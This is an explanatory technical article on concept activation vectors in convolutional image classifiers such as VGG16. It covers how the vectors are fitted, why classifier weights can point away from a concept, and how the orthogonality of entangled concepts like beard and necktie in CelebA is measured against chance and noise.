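# Concept activation vectors and the orthogonality of entangled concept directions in convolutional networks

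## How a concept can be a direction in a network's activations

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes from an input, that represents a concept people can name, such as "beard" or "striped". Researchers compute a CAV from images with the concept and images without it. They can then use it to test how a trained network handles the concept, for instance whether stripes make an image classifier more likely to answer "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method.

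Concepts that often occur together can have vectors that point in similar directions. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, beards and neckties both occur mostly in images of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vectors for the two are similar. (The labels are "No Beard" and "Wearing Necktie", so a beard vector is the "No Beard" vector with its sign reversed.) Someone who adds the necktie vector to a network's activations therefore cannot be sure how much of the result concerns neckties. Kim and colleagues had already noticed something similar with brown hair and black hair, whose vectors are often far from orthogonal (at right angles). They considered this natural and expected, and even useful for fine comparisons between related concepts. Whether it is a problem depends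 on what the vectors are used for.

### From an image to a vector

A convolutional network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another. VGG16, which Simonyan and Zisserman presented in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer runs 64 small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the 27 numbers in a patch of 3 × 3 pixels by 27 learned weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. These outputs form a grid called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. The 64 feature maps together make up the layer's output, an array of 224 × 224 × 64 numbers. Every convolutional layer outputs an array of this form, height × width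 × channels, with one channel per filter.

VGG16 also shrinks the maps at five points by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 square. Height and width fall from 224 through 112, 56, 28 and 14 to 7, while the number of channels grows to 512. The last of the thirteen convolutional layers outputs a 14 × 14 × 512 array (100,352 numbers), which the final max-pooling reduces to 7 × 7 × 512 (25,088 numbers). Papers may use "the last convolutional layer" for either array, so it's worth checking which one is meant.

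A CAV is a vector, or list of numbers, so the array has to become a vector too. The simplest way is flattening, which lists all the entries in a fixed order. Kim and colleagues did this. For the 7 × 7 × 512 array, it gives a vector with 25,088 entries, each belonging to one channel at one position. The other common way is spatial pooling, which replaces each feature map with a single number, usually its average. That leaves 512 entries, one per channel.

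Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The first channel has a 4 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and the second has a 1 everywhere. Flattening gives (0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), and averaging each channel gives (1, 1). If the object that activated the first channel moves to the bottom left corner, the flattened vector changes to (0, 0, 4, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), while the averaged vector stays at (1, 1). Averaging also makes a strong response in one corner indistinguishable from a faint response across the whole image, because both average to 1.

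Whether to use flattened or averaged activations depends on the purpose. A vector from flattened activations can encode a location along with a concept. For example, *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes CAVs that represent striped objects on the right of the image rather than striped objects in general. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) compared full and averaged activations in six networks, including object detectors, and found that averaging can make CAVs more stable, which means, among other things, that repeating the training from a different starting point gives a similar vector. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) instead averages the finished CAV over positions. If the CAV is just one mean subtracted from another, this gives the same result as averaging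 the activations first.

### Directions in latent space

An image's activation, written z, is the vector a layer produces for that image. The layer's latent space is the space of all activations it can produce, and each image is a point in it. In the VGG16 example, this space has 25,088 dimensions, and no point has a negative coordinate because the filters never output negative values. A concept's direction can still have negative entries, which mean that the corresponding entries of z fall when the concept is present.

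Choosing a layer cuts the network in two. If x is the image and y the output, then

$$z = g(x), \qquad y = h(z),$$

where g is everything up to and including the chosen layer and h is everything after it. In VGG16, with the cut after the final max-pooling, g consists of the thirteen convolutional layers and their pooling steps, and h of three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The original version ends in 1,000 class scores. Erogullari and colleagues trained theirs on a smaller task, telling blond hair from other hair.

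The cut is useful because the image affects y only through z. An experimenter can change z by hand, run h alone, and see what the rest of the network does with the change. The choice between flattening and averaging matters here because the h of VGG16 needs all 25,088 numbers. To add a 512-entry averaged CAV to the activations, an experimenter must first copy it to each of the 49 positions. This problem goes away in many newer networks, which average each feature map just before the final classification, as *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) points out.

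Each layer has its own g and its own latent space, so a CAV applies only to the layer it was computed from. The best layer depends on the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) write in *Navigating Neural Space* that networks learn simple concepts, such as colours and edges, in earlier layers and more abstract ones, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin, in later layers.

None of this yet implies that a concept should correspond to a direction. That is a further assumption. Imagine two versions of a photograph that differ only in whether the man in it wears a necktie. The assumption is that

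$$z_{\text{with}} \approx z_{\text{without}} + s\,v,$$

where v is the same vector for every photograph and s is a positive number that can vary from one photograph to the next. In two dimensions, with v = (4, 3) and s = 1, a necktie would move one photograph from (2, 1) to (6, 4) and another from (0, 5) to (4, 8). The starting points differ, but the shift is the same.

The claim that a concept is a direction is quite strong, because it requires a necktie on a child in sunlight to move the activations in the same direction as a necktie on a newsreader in a studio, and nothing in the design of a convolutional network guarantees that. Kim and colleagues supported the claim with earlier work in which linear methods had recovered meaningful directions. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) state it as a working assumption and acknowledge research on concepts that networks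 encode non-linearly. The main alternatives are to look for a concept in a single neuron, in a subspace of several dimensions, or in a region of the latent space. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, one whose vector has a single non-zero entry.

If the assumption is false for some concept, a linear method will usually detect that concept poorly, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues consider this failure easy to catch. They worry more about a method finding a direction that works well but belongs to something correlated with the concept. Pahde and colleagues treat an activation as the sum of a signal, which depends on the concept in question, and a distractor, which contains random noise and the signals of all the other concepts. For the concept "necktie", a beard is part of the distractor. Its signal would cancel out when comparing matched pairs of photographs, but CelebA has only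 a group of people with neckties and a group without, and the groups differ in much more than neckties.

### Angles and scores

The remaining tools are geometric. Two dimensions are enough to show them, because the formulas for 25,088 dimensions are the same but with more terms. In this invented example, the beard vector is u = (3, 4) and the necktie vector is v = (4, 3).

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so u · v = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself: for u that is √(9 + 16) = 5, and v has length 5 too. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths,

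$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{24}{5 \times 5} = 0.96,$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. Length has no effect on it: (6, 8) is twice as long as u and has the same cosine similarity with v. Sign does have an effect. The "No Beard" vector would be (−3, −4), and its cosine similarity with v is −0.96, although it describes the same overlap.

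Two vectors are orthogonal when their cosine similarity is 0. The vector (4, −3) is orthogonal to the beard vector u, since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. If two vectors are orthogonal, adding one to an activation doesn't change the activation's dot product with the other. The beard vector and the necktie vector v are not orthogonal. The activation (2, 1) has a dot product of 11 with v. Adding u moves the activation to (5, 5) and raises the dot product to 35. That is an increase of 24, almost as much as the 25 that adding v itself would produce. If the necktie vector were (4, −3) instead, the dot product would be 5 both before and after adding u.

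A space with m dimensions can hold at most m mutually orthogonal vectors. With 25,088 dimensions, or even 512, all 40 attributes in CelebA could have orthogonal vectors, so a shortage of dimensions does not force the vectors for beard and necktie to point in similar directions. A network may well encode far more than the 40 labelled concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mention the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is possible because a space can hold exponentially many directions that are only approximately orthogonal.

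A linear classifier turns a direction into a yes-or-no answer. It computes w · z + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and answers yes if the result is positive. Take four invented photographs:

| Photograph | Activation z | Beard | u · z | v · z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | yes | 28 | 28 |
| B | (2, 3) | yes | 18 | 17 |
| C | (4, 2) | no | 20 | 22 |
| D | (2, 1) | no | 10 | 11 |

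With w = u and b = −15, the results are 13, 3, 5 and −5, so the classifier is right about A, B and D and wrong about C. The boundary between yes and no is the line where 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 15. It passes through (5, 0) and (1, 3), and the step from the first point to the second, (−4, 3), has a dot product of 0 with u. The weight vector is always at right angles to the boundary and points towards the "yes" side, which is why Kim and colleagues could use it as a CAV. This also holds in more dimensions, where the boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane.

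Such a boundary is very easy to find in high dimensions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers for 148 concepts on activations from ResNet50, another convolutional network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each concept. All 148 classified every training image correctly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81%. They separated the training images perfectly mostly because the activations had far more coordinates than there were images.

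Accuracy also depends on b. If b were −19 instead of −15, the same direction u would classify only A and D correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The four photographs give four pairs of a bearded and an unbearded face. With the scores u · z, A scores higher than both C and D, and B scores higher than D but lower than C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75 for any b.

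Computing a CAV's AUROC requires only its dot products with the activations, not b. Erogullari and colleagues score their CAVs this way and treat the result as a proxy for whether a vector points in the correct direction. The last column of the table shows one limit of that proxy. The necktie vector v ranks the four photographs in the same order as before, so it also gets an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting beards.

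## Computing a concept activation vector

In practice, a researcher has to estimate a concept vector, such as the beard vector (3, 4), from images. Kim and colleagues described the original procedure. The researcher picks a layer, collects positive images that show the concept and negative images that don't, runs them through the network up to that layer, and records the activations. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations, and the classifier's weight vector is the CAV.

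The two groups of images together form the probe dataset. Positive images are usually scarcer. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that a typical concept has about 50 positive images in Broden, a widely used collection of images with concept labels. Negative images are easy to get because they can be drawn at random from the network's training images. Kim and colleagues also allowed negatives that show a contrasting concept. For example, dotted patterns could be the negatives for "striped".

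The negatives matter because a CAV only describes how the positives differ from them. Nicolson and colleagues tried two kinds of negatives on a ResNet50 that they had retrained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as negatives, the classifiers for medical concepts were 50 to 65% accurate, which is little better than guessing. With images that experts had labelled as free of the relevant structure, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. But this also changed what the vector meant. For example, the vector for "irregular streaks" now described how those images differed from images with no streaks, rather than from skin images in general.

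The vector's sign is correct unless someone has swapped the labels. Its length means little by itself, because if every activation doubled, weights half as large would give the same predictions. Length doesn't affect cosine similarity or AUROC, but it does affect steering, which adds activation along a CAV to insert a concept or removes it to suppress one. When Nicolson and colleagues add CAVs to activations, they scale the CAVs by a small factor and by the average length of the activations in that layer.

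The last step is to test the classifier on held-out images. In high dimensions, a perfect score on the training images is very weak evidence that the classifier has learned the concept, as the 148 ResNet50 classifiers showed. Nicolson and colleagues put the typical accuracy of CAV classifiers at 80 to 95%. High accuracy on held-out images shows that the layer contains enough information to detect the concept, but the vector may still represent something correlated with it.

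### Two ways to fit the vector

Stack the activations of n images as the rows of a matrix A, and collect their labels in a vector t, with +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. In its usual form, ridge regression looks for the weights h and the constant b that minimise

$$\|t - Ah - b\mathbf{1}\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|^2 .$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, so Ah + b**1** contains one predicted label per image. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

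Other linear classifiers differ in what they penalise. Kim and colleagues' original implementation defaults to a support vector machine, which penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Logistic regression models the probability that an image shows the concept. Pahde and colleagues call the weight vector of any such classifier a filter-CAV. The term "filter" here comes from neuroimaging and is unrelated to the filters in a convolutional layer.

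Their own proposal, the pattern-CAV, turns the regression round. Instead of predicting labels from activations, it predicts activations from labels, and minimises

$$\|A - t h^\top - \mathbf{1} b^\top\|_F ,$$

where the subscript F means that the norm runs over all entries of the matrix, and b is now a vector because each entry of an activation needs its own constant. The problem splits into one simple regression per entry. Each has the textbook solution, the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label:

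$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z, t)}{\sigma_t^2} = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma_t^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar z)(t_i - \bar t).$$

With yes-or-no labels this is just one mean subtracted from another. To see why, write the labels as 1 and 0, and let p be the share of positive images, so that the average label is p as well. Each positive image then contributes (z − z̄)(1 − p) to the sum, and each negative image contributes −(z − z̄)p. If m₊ and m₋ are the mean activations of the two groups, the covariance is

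$$p(1-p)(m_+ - \bar z) - (1-p)p\,(m_- - \bar z) = p(1-p)(m_+ - m_-).$$

The variance of the labels is also p(1 − p), so dividing by it leaves m₊ − m₋. With labels of +1 and −1, the vector is half as long and points in the same direction.

FastCAV, a method by Schmalwasser and colleagues, is nearly identical to the pattern-CAV. According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), it subtracts the mean of all the images, positive and negative, from the mean of the positives. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so FastCAV gives the pattern-CAV multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the fraction of images that are positive. The two vectors point in the same direction, so they are interchangeable when only angles matter. Neither method trains a classifier, which saves time. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression.

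### Why classifier weights can point away from the concept

The four photographs from the previous section show how the two kinds of vector differ. The mean activation is (3, 3.5) for the bearded faces A and B and (3, 1.5) for the unbearded faces C and D, so the pattern-CAV is (0, 2). Adding it to C's activation gives A's, and adding it to D's gives B's.

Ridge regression without a penalty (λ = 0) gives weights in the direction (−1, 2) instead, and so does a support vector machine that insists on separating the groups perfectly. It may seem odd that the first entry is negative, since the first coordinate has the same average in both groups. The reason is that the photographs differ in something besides beards. Each activation is a multiple of (2, 1), plus (0, 2) if there is a beard:

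| Photograph | Activation | Multiple of (2, 1) | Beard part | Score with (0, 2) | Score with (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | 2 | (0, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| B | (2, 3) | 1 | (0, 2) | 6 | 4 |
| C | (4, 2) | 2 | none | 4 | 0 |
| D | (2, 1) | 1 | none | 2 | 0 |

Suppose bright lighting, a distractor for the beard concept, changes the activations by (2, 1). The weights (−1, 2) are orthogonal to this change, so they cancel the effect of lighting and give a score that depends only on the beard. This makes them ideal for detecting beards, but they point about 27 degrees away from the direction in which a beard changes the activations. Steering with them also lowers the first coordinate, which beards don't affect.

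The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Without a penalty, the regression weights point in the same direction as the pattern-CAV multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. This multiplication turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot. A larger λ weakens this correction, and with a very large λ the ridge weights point almost exactly along the pattern-CAV. The strength of the penalty can therefore change the vector's angle considerably. Pahde and colleagues count this dependence among the drawbacks of filter-CAVs, since the pattern-CAV has no such setting.

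They also ran two experiments on simulated activations in two dimensions. Half of the points have the concept, which adds (1, 0) to their activations, and every point receives random noise of equal strength in both dimensions. The true concept direction is therefore the horizontal axis.

The scaling experiment multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 1,000, as if one channel of a network produced much larger numbers than another. The concept now adds (1000, 0), and the horizontal entry of the pattern-CAV grows by the same factor. In logistic regression, the horizontal weight shrinks by that factor, because a thousandth of the weight now produces the same scores. Suppose the weights were (5, 0.1) before the scaling, about 1 degree from the true direction. Afterwards they are (0.005, 0.1), about 87 degrees from it, although the classifier's predictions are the same. Rescaling the features before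 fitting avoids this, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who train CAVs commonly skip that step.

The noise-rotation experiment adds a second source of noise, with a variance of 1, along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Consider all weight vectors of the form (1, w). Each of them puts the same average distance between the scores of the two groups, so a classifier does best with the one whose scores vary least within a group. If the original noise has variance σ², that within-group variance is

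$$\sigma^2(1 + w^2) + (\sin\tau + w\cos\tau)^2,$$

and it is smallest at

$$w = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}.$$

For example, w is −2/3 when τ = 45° and σ² = 0.25. The vector (1, −2/3) points 34 degrees away from the concept direction, but it reduces the variance from 0.75 to 0.42. The value of w is zero only when the noise is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the concept direction. Pahde and colleagues show that logistic regression and support vector machines are both biased toward the less noisy direction. The pattern-CAV is (1, 0) on average for any τ, because the noise does not shift the mean of either group on average.

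Repeating the experiment in 1,024 dimensions, with the concept in one dimension and 100 additional distractor signals in others, gave the same result. These results depend on the distractors being independent of the label. If bearded faces tend to appear with neckties, for example, the neckties shift the mean of the bearded group, and the pattern-CAV contains the necktie signal too.

### A test against known directions

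The true direction isn't known in advance in a trained network, as it is in a simulation, so Pahde and colleagues built pairs of images that differ only in the concept. If x⁺ is the image with the concept and x⁻ is the same image without it, the true direction for that pair is the difference between their activations, g(x⁺) − g(x⁻). The alignment of a CAV is its average cosine similarity with these differences. In the example with the four photographs, A and C form one pair and B and D the other. The pattern-CAV would have an alignment of 1 and the filter-CAV 0.89.

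Such pairs require concepts that an experimenter can insert or remove at will, which the team arranged in three datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Concept | Where it occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 25,331 | a timestamp printed on the photograph | 1% of melanoma images |
| Pediatric Bone Age (X-rays of hands) | 12,611 | increased brightness | 20% of the images in one of five age groups |
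| FunnyBirds (computer-generated birds) | 6,000 | a particular beak or wing | every bird of the class that it defines |

For FunnyBirds, removing the concept means replacing it with another random part of the same kind, for instance one yellow beak with a different yellow beak. The rest of the bird stays the same.

Pahde and colleagues then compared pattern-CAVs with vectors from a support vector machine in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. The pattern-CAVs had statistically significantly higher alignment in every layer and on all three datasets. The support vector machine had the higher AUROC, as expected of a method built to separate the groups. Other convolutional networks, including ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, showed the same trend. Rescaling the activations first improved the alignment of the filter-CAVs, but it remained lower than that of the pattern-CAVs. The filter-CAVs were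 further from the true values in vector entries with high variance, which fits the explanation from the simulations.

The difference widened as the team mislabelled more images without a timestamp as having one. The filter-CAVs got worse quickly, while the pattern-CAV stayed close to the true direction. This matters for real datasets, where some labels are bound to be wrong.

The alignment measure suits the pattern-CAV because the average of the paired differences is a difference of means. This seems fair if the aim is to imitate a concept's effect on the activations, as in steering. Pahde and colleagues suggest that filter-CAVs may be better for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. They also test each vector on its own and leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

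### Layers, positions and random draws

Even with the method settled, the same concept can produce quite different vectors. The choice of layer is one cause. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether a vector v₁ in one layer and a vector v₂ in a later one could ever be equivalent, so that

$$f(z + v_1) = f(z) + v_2$$

for every activation z, where f is the part of the network between the two layers. They prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats itself with period v₁, and they consider it unlikely that a network would be like that. The rule that turns negative sums into zero is already enough to cause trouble. If a filter's sum rises from 1 to 3, its output rises by 2, but if the sum rises from −5 to −3, the output stays at 0. No single v₂ can match both.

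Nicolson and colleagues also measured the mismatch in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the concept "striped". An error remained even when they optimised v₂ to match v₁. Ordinary CAVs had a larger error, but a smaller one than random vectors, so the two layers' vectors do have something in common. Accuracy at detecting stripes was above 96% in every layer tested. They speculate that the vectors capture different components of the same concept. An angle between two concepts is therefore specific to a layer and may well be different in the next one.

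Position is another cause if the researcher flattens the activations, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest a simple check for it. For a VGG16 vector, the researcher reshapes the 25,088 entries into a 7 × 7 × 512 array and computes the length of the 512-entry vector at each of the 49 positions. The resulting 7 × 7 map shows how the full vector's weight is distributed across the image.

To test the check, they generated images of simple shapes, controlling the colour, texture and position of everything in them. When the concept could appear anywhere, the map was even on average, although individual vectors could be uneven. When it appeared only on the left or only on the right, the map showed this. The same happened with ImageNet photographs when they greyed out the middle or the edges. Someone who wants a vector for stripes in general should therefore vary the position of the stripes in the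 positive images, or average over positions.

A CAV also changes with the random draw of negative images, even if the layer, the positives and the method stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau define the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries over such draws. For a difference of means, only the mean of the N negatives changes, because the positives are fixed. The negatives are drawn independently, so the variance of their mean is the variance of a single negative divided by N. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variability of logistic regression vectors also shrinks in proportion to 1/N under fairly mild conditions, one of which is that the random images surround the mean of the concept images in every direction of the latent space.

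In their experiments, N ranged from 10 to 300. For each value they computed 50 vectors from separate draws, and they repeated this ten times. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in ResNet50, two other convolutional networks, and other kinds of models, including a vision transformer and text classifiers. Using ten times as many negatives therefore reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation of an entry to about a third. In a comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time. For steering, they recommend the difference of means with as many random images as the budget allows.

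Another source of instability in filter-CAVs is that many directions can classify the images almost equally well. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, rotated a classifier's vector in two and three dimensions and found that the classification loss stayed relatively low over a wide range of angles, more so in three dimensions than in two. Small differences in the sample can therefore change the vector's direction. When Pahde and colleagues drew new points from the same two overlapping clouds, the direction of the support vector machine changed from draw to draw, while the pattern-CAV kept pointing in the right direction.

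With only 50 positive images, the mean of the positives remains uncertain however many negatives are added, so Schnoor and colleagues treat both groups as random samples. A stable vector can also be wrong, if the classifier consistently learns a direction that cancels distractors. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class output. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this score can keep fluctuating after the vector has stabilized.

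Wenkmann and Garreau report that the different methods gave very similar vectors in their experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the clear gap that Pahde and colleagues measured. Strong penalties on the weights could explain the similarity, since they pull a filter-CAV towards the pattern-CAV. Differences between the layers and concepts involved could also explain it. Computing both vectors for a concept and measuring the angle between them takes little effort and gives some idea of how much of an angle between two concepts might be due to the method.

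## Measuring how orthogonal a set of concept directions is

To compare many concepts at once, researchers put the cosine similarities of all pairs into a cosine matrix, a table with one row and one column per concept. All the vectors must come from the same layer, and they should also come from the same method. Suppose three vectors have these invented values:

| | Beard | Necktie | Lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
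| Beard | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Necktie | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Lipstick | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1 |

The diagonal of the cosine similarity matrix contains only ones because every vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. That leaves one value for each pair of concepts, or n(n − 1)/2 values for n concepts, which is 3 for three concepts and 780 for forty.

Erogullari and colleagues condense each row into an orthogonality score. For concept i in a set of n concepts with vectors c₁ to cₙ, the score is

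$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(c_i, c_j)| .$$

A vector's score is 1 if it is orthogonal to all the others and 0 if all the vectors lie on the same line. Beard has a score of 1 − (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, necktie 1 − (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.50, and lipstick 1 − (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. The average orthogonality, Ō, is the mean of these scores, 0.50 here. Ō is also 1 minus the mean absolute cosine over all pairs, since each pair counts toward the scores of both its members.

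The formula takes absolute values, so opposed directions also count as entangled. Adding the beard vector to an activation has the side effects of raising the activation's dot product with the necktie vector and lowering its dot product with the lipstick vector. Replacing "Beard" with "No Beard" only reverses signs, so the absolute values also keep the scores the same.

Without the absolute value bars, positive and negative cosines would cancel. Beard would score 0.95, lipstick 1.45, and the average would be 1.1. *Deciphering Personalization* (2025), which concerns image generators, adds up signed cosines to remove redundant concepts, such as "vivid" from a list that already contains "vibrant". With a signed sum, a concept that has one near-synonym and one near-opposite in the list can wrongly appear distinct because their cosines cancel.

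The matrix itself should keep the signs of the cosines, because they are informative. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative cosines between mutually exclusive concepts, such as the colours of a shape. They write that the vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green".

### The 40 attributes of CelebA

Erogullari and colleagues computed pattern-CAVs for all 40 CelebA attributes in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. The matrix comparing these vectors has two distinct blocks along its diagonal. The first contains attributes associated with women, such as "Heavy Makeup", "Wearing Lipstick" and "No Beard", and the second contains attributes associated with men, such as "Male", "Mustache", "Goatee" and "Wearing Necktie". Vectors within a block tend to point in similar directions, while vectors from different blocks can point in opposite directions, as those for mustaches and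 makeup do. "High Cheekbones", "Smiling" and "Mouth Slightly Open" also have very similar vectors.

Next to this matrix, Erogullari and colleagues print a second matrix showing the correlations between the labels, which are computed without a network. The correlations are positive for attributes that often occur in the same photographs and negative for attributes that rarely do. The same two blocks appear in this second matrix, and they attribute the blocks in the first matrix to these correlations.

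That comparison is visual, but one could quantify it by correlating the 780 cosines with the 780 label correlations. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) compare cosine matrices this way in *From Stories to Features*, although theirs come from language models and cover 1,036 concepts, or 536,130 pairs. The correlation describes only the pattern of the cosines, so it would be the same if they were all half as large.

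### What the average hides

In a set of 40 concepts where one pair has a cosine of 0.9 and all other pairs are orthogonal, each member of that pair would score 1 − 0.9/39 = 0.977, and Ō would be 0.999. A concept that had a cosine of 0.023 with each of the other 39 would also score 0.977, though overlaps that small would hardly matter for most purposes. If the set contained only the two overlapping concepts, each would score 0.1.

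The scores therefore depend on which concepts are in the set. Adding a fourth concept that is orthogonal to the other three in the invented example raises beard's score from 0.45 to 0.63 and Ō from 0.50 to 0.75, although the original vectors are unchanged. Adding near-duplicates can lower the scores. CelebA has five labels for facial hair ("No Beard", "Mustache", "Goatee", "Sideburns" and "5 o'Clock Shadow"), so a necktie vector that overlaps with facial hair in general is penalized once for each label.

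None of this matters much when Ō tracks changes in a fixed set of concepts, which is how Erogullari and colleagues use it while separating their vectors. Comparing Ō between studies with different concepts is much less informative.

The simplest remedy is to report the largest absolute cosines alongside the average, and to name each concept's nearest neighbour. The largest cosines can be far above the typical one, as in the language-model vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues, each of which contrasts a concept with its opposite. The vector for warmth versus coldness has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035, but a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with care versus harm.

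### How much overlap to expect by chance

Unrelated vectors are rarely exactly orthogonal. To find the typical cosine between two random directions in m dimensions, turn the coordinate axes so that the first vector points along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector, if that vector has length 1. The squares of its m entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so the average square is 1/m. For large m the entry is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. The mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

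$$\text{mean } |\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}} .$$

The expected absolute cosine between two random directions is 0.035 for the 512 entries of an averaged VGG16 activation and 0.005 for the 25,088 entries of a flattened one. Random directions would therefore have an Ō of about 0.965 in the first case and 0.995 in the second. An Ō of 0.97 is slightly better than chance for averaged activations and worse than chance for flattened ones. The largest of 780 random cosines is typically about 0.15 with 512 entries and 0.02 with 25,088.

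The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, and for vectors computed from real activations they aren't. Suppose someone shuffles the labels of a concept and computes a pattern-CAV. The result is the difference between the means of two random groups of images. Those means differ most in directions in which the activations vary a lot, so two such vectors both lie largely in the same few directions. If λ₁ to λₘ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations, the number of dimensions that matters is roughly

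$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_m^2} .$$

This equals m if all the variances are equal. If 12 of 512 directions have a variance of 100 and the other 500 have a variance of 1, it is only 24. The chance level then rises from 0.035 to about 0.16.

The chance level is easier to measure than to calculate. To measure it, the researcher shuffles each concept's labels separately, recomputes the vectors with the same method and the same numbers of images, records the absolute cosines, and repeats this many times. Nicolson and colleagues used two kinds of random vector as references when they compared layers. One had random entries, and the other came from a classifier trained to separate two sets of random images. Only the second reflects the uneven variance of the activations.

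The baseline also has to share images between concepts in the same way as the real data. Suppose two concepts have 50 positives each and use the same 50 negatives. If all 150 images are random, the two pattern-CAVs are m₁ − m₀ and m₂ − m₀, where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the positives, m₀ is the mean of the negatives, and all three differ only by chance. The random error in m₀ enters both vectors and makes up half of each vector's squared length on average, so their cosine is about 0.5. With separate negatives, the cosine would be about zero on average.

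An untrained network is another useful baseline. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measured the similarity between vectors for different concepts in image encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors for other systems to use. The average was about 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained encoders and 0.32 in an encoder with random weights, so training seems to have reduced the overlap. A cosine of 0.3 in a trained network may therefore be left over from before training, which the formula for random directions would not show.

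### Noise can hide an overlap

A vector estimated from a limited number of images is the true vector plus an error. If the errors of two vectors are independent, they do not change the expected dot product. But they do make both vectors longer, and since the cosine divides by the lengths, it shrinks. If the true vector is v and s² is the sum of the variances of its entries, which Wenkmann and Garreau use as their measure of variability, then

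$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}, \qquad R = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + s^2} .$$

Poor estimates make concepts look more orthogonal than they are. For example, if a beard vector and a necktie vector each have a true length of 5 and an s² of 25, and their true cosine is 0.6, then R is 25/50 = 0.5 and the measured cosine is about 0.3.

Split-half vectors reveal the problem. The researcher divides the positives and the negatives of one concept into two random halves, computes a vector from each half, and measures the cosine h between the two. Without noise h would be 1. Halving the data doubles s² to 50, so in the example h would be about 25/75, or one third. The standard formula for going from half the data to all of it is

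$$R = \frac{2h}{1 + h} ,$$

which gives 0.5 again. Dividing the measured 0.3 by √(0.5 × 0.5) recovers the true cosine of 0.6. When h is close to zero, the correction divides by a small and uncertain number, and it can even produce a cosine above 1. Collecting more images is the better solution in that case.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured this agreement for language models. Each of their vectors is the difference between the mean activations on stories that express a concept and on stories that express its opposite. With 8 stories on each side, two independently computed vectors for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With that much noise, two different concepts with a true cosine of 0.9 would have a measured cosine of 0.35 to 0.42. The cosine between vectors for the same concept rose to 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, and to 0.994 to 0.995 between the two halves of the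 full set of 1,000. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93 with only 8 stories, so a vector can detect its concept reasonably well while its angles with other vectors are still unreliable.

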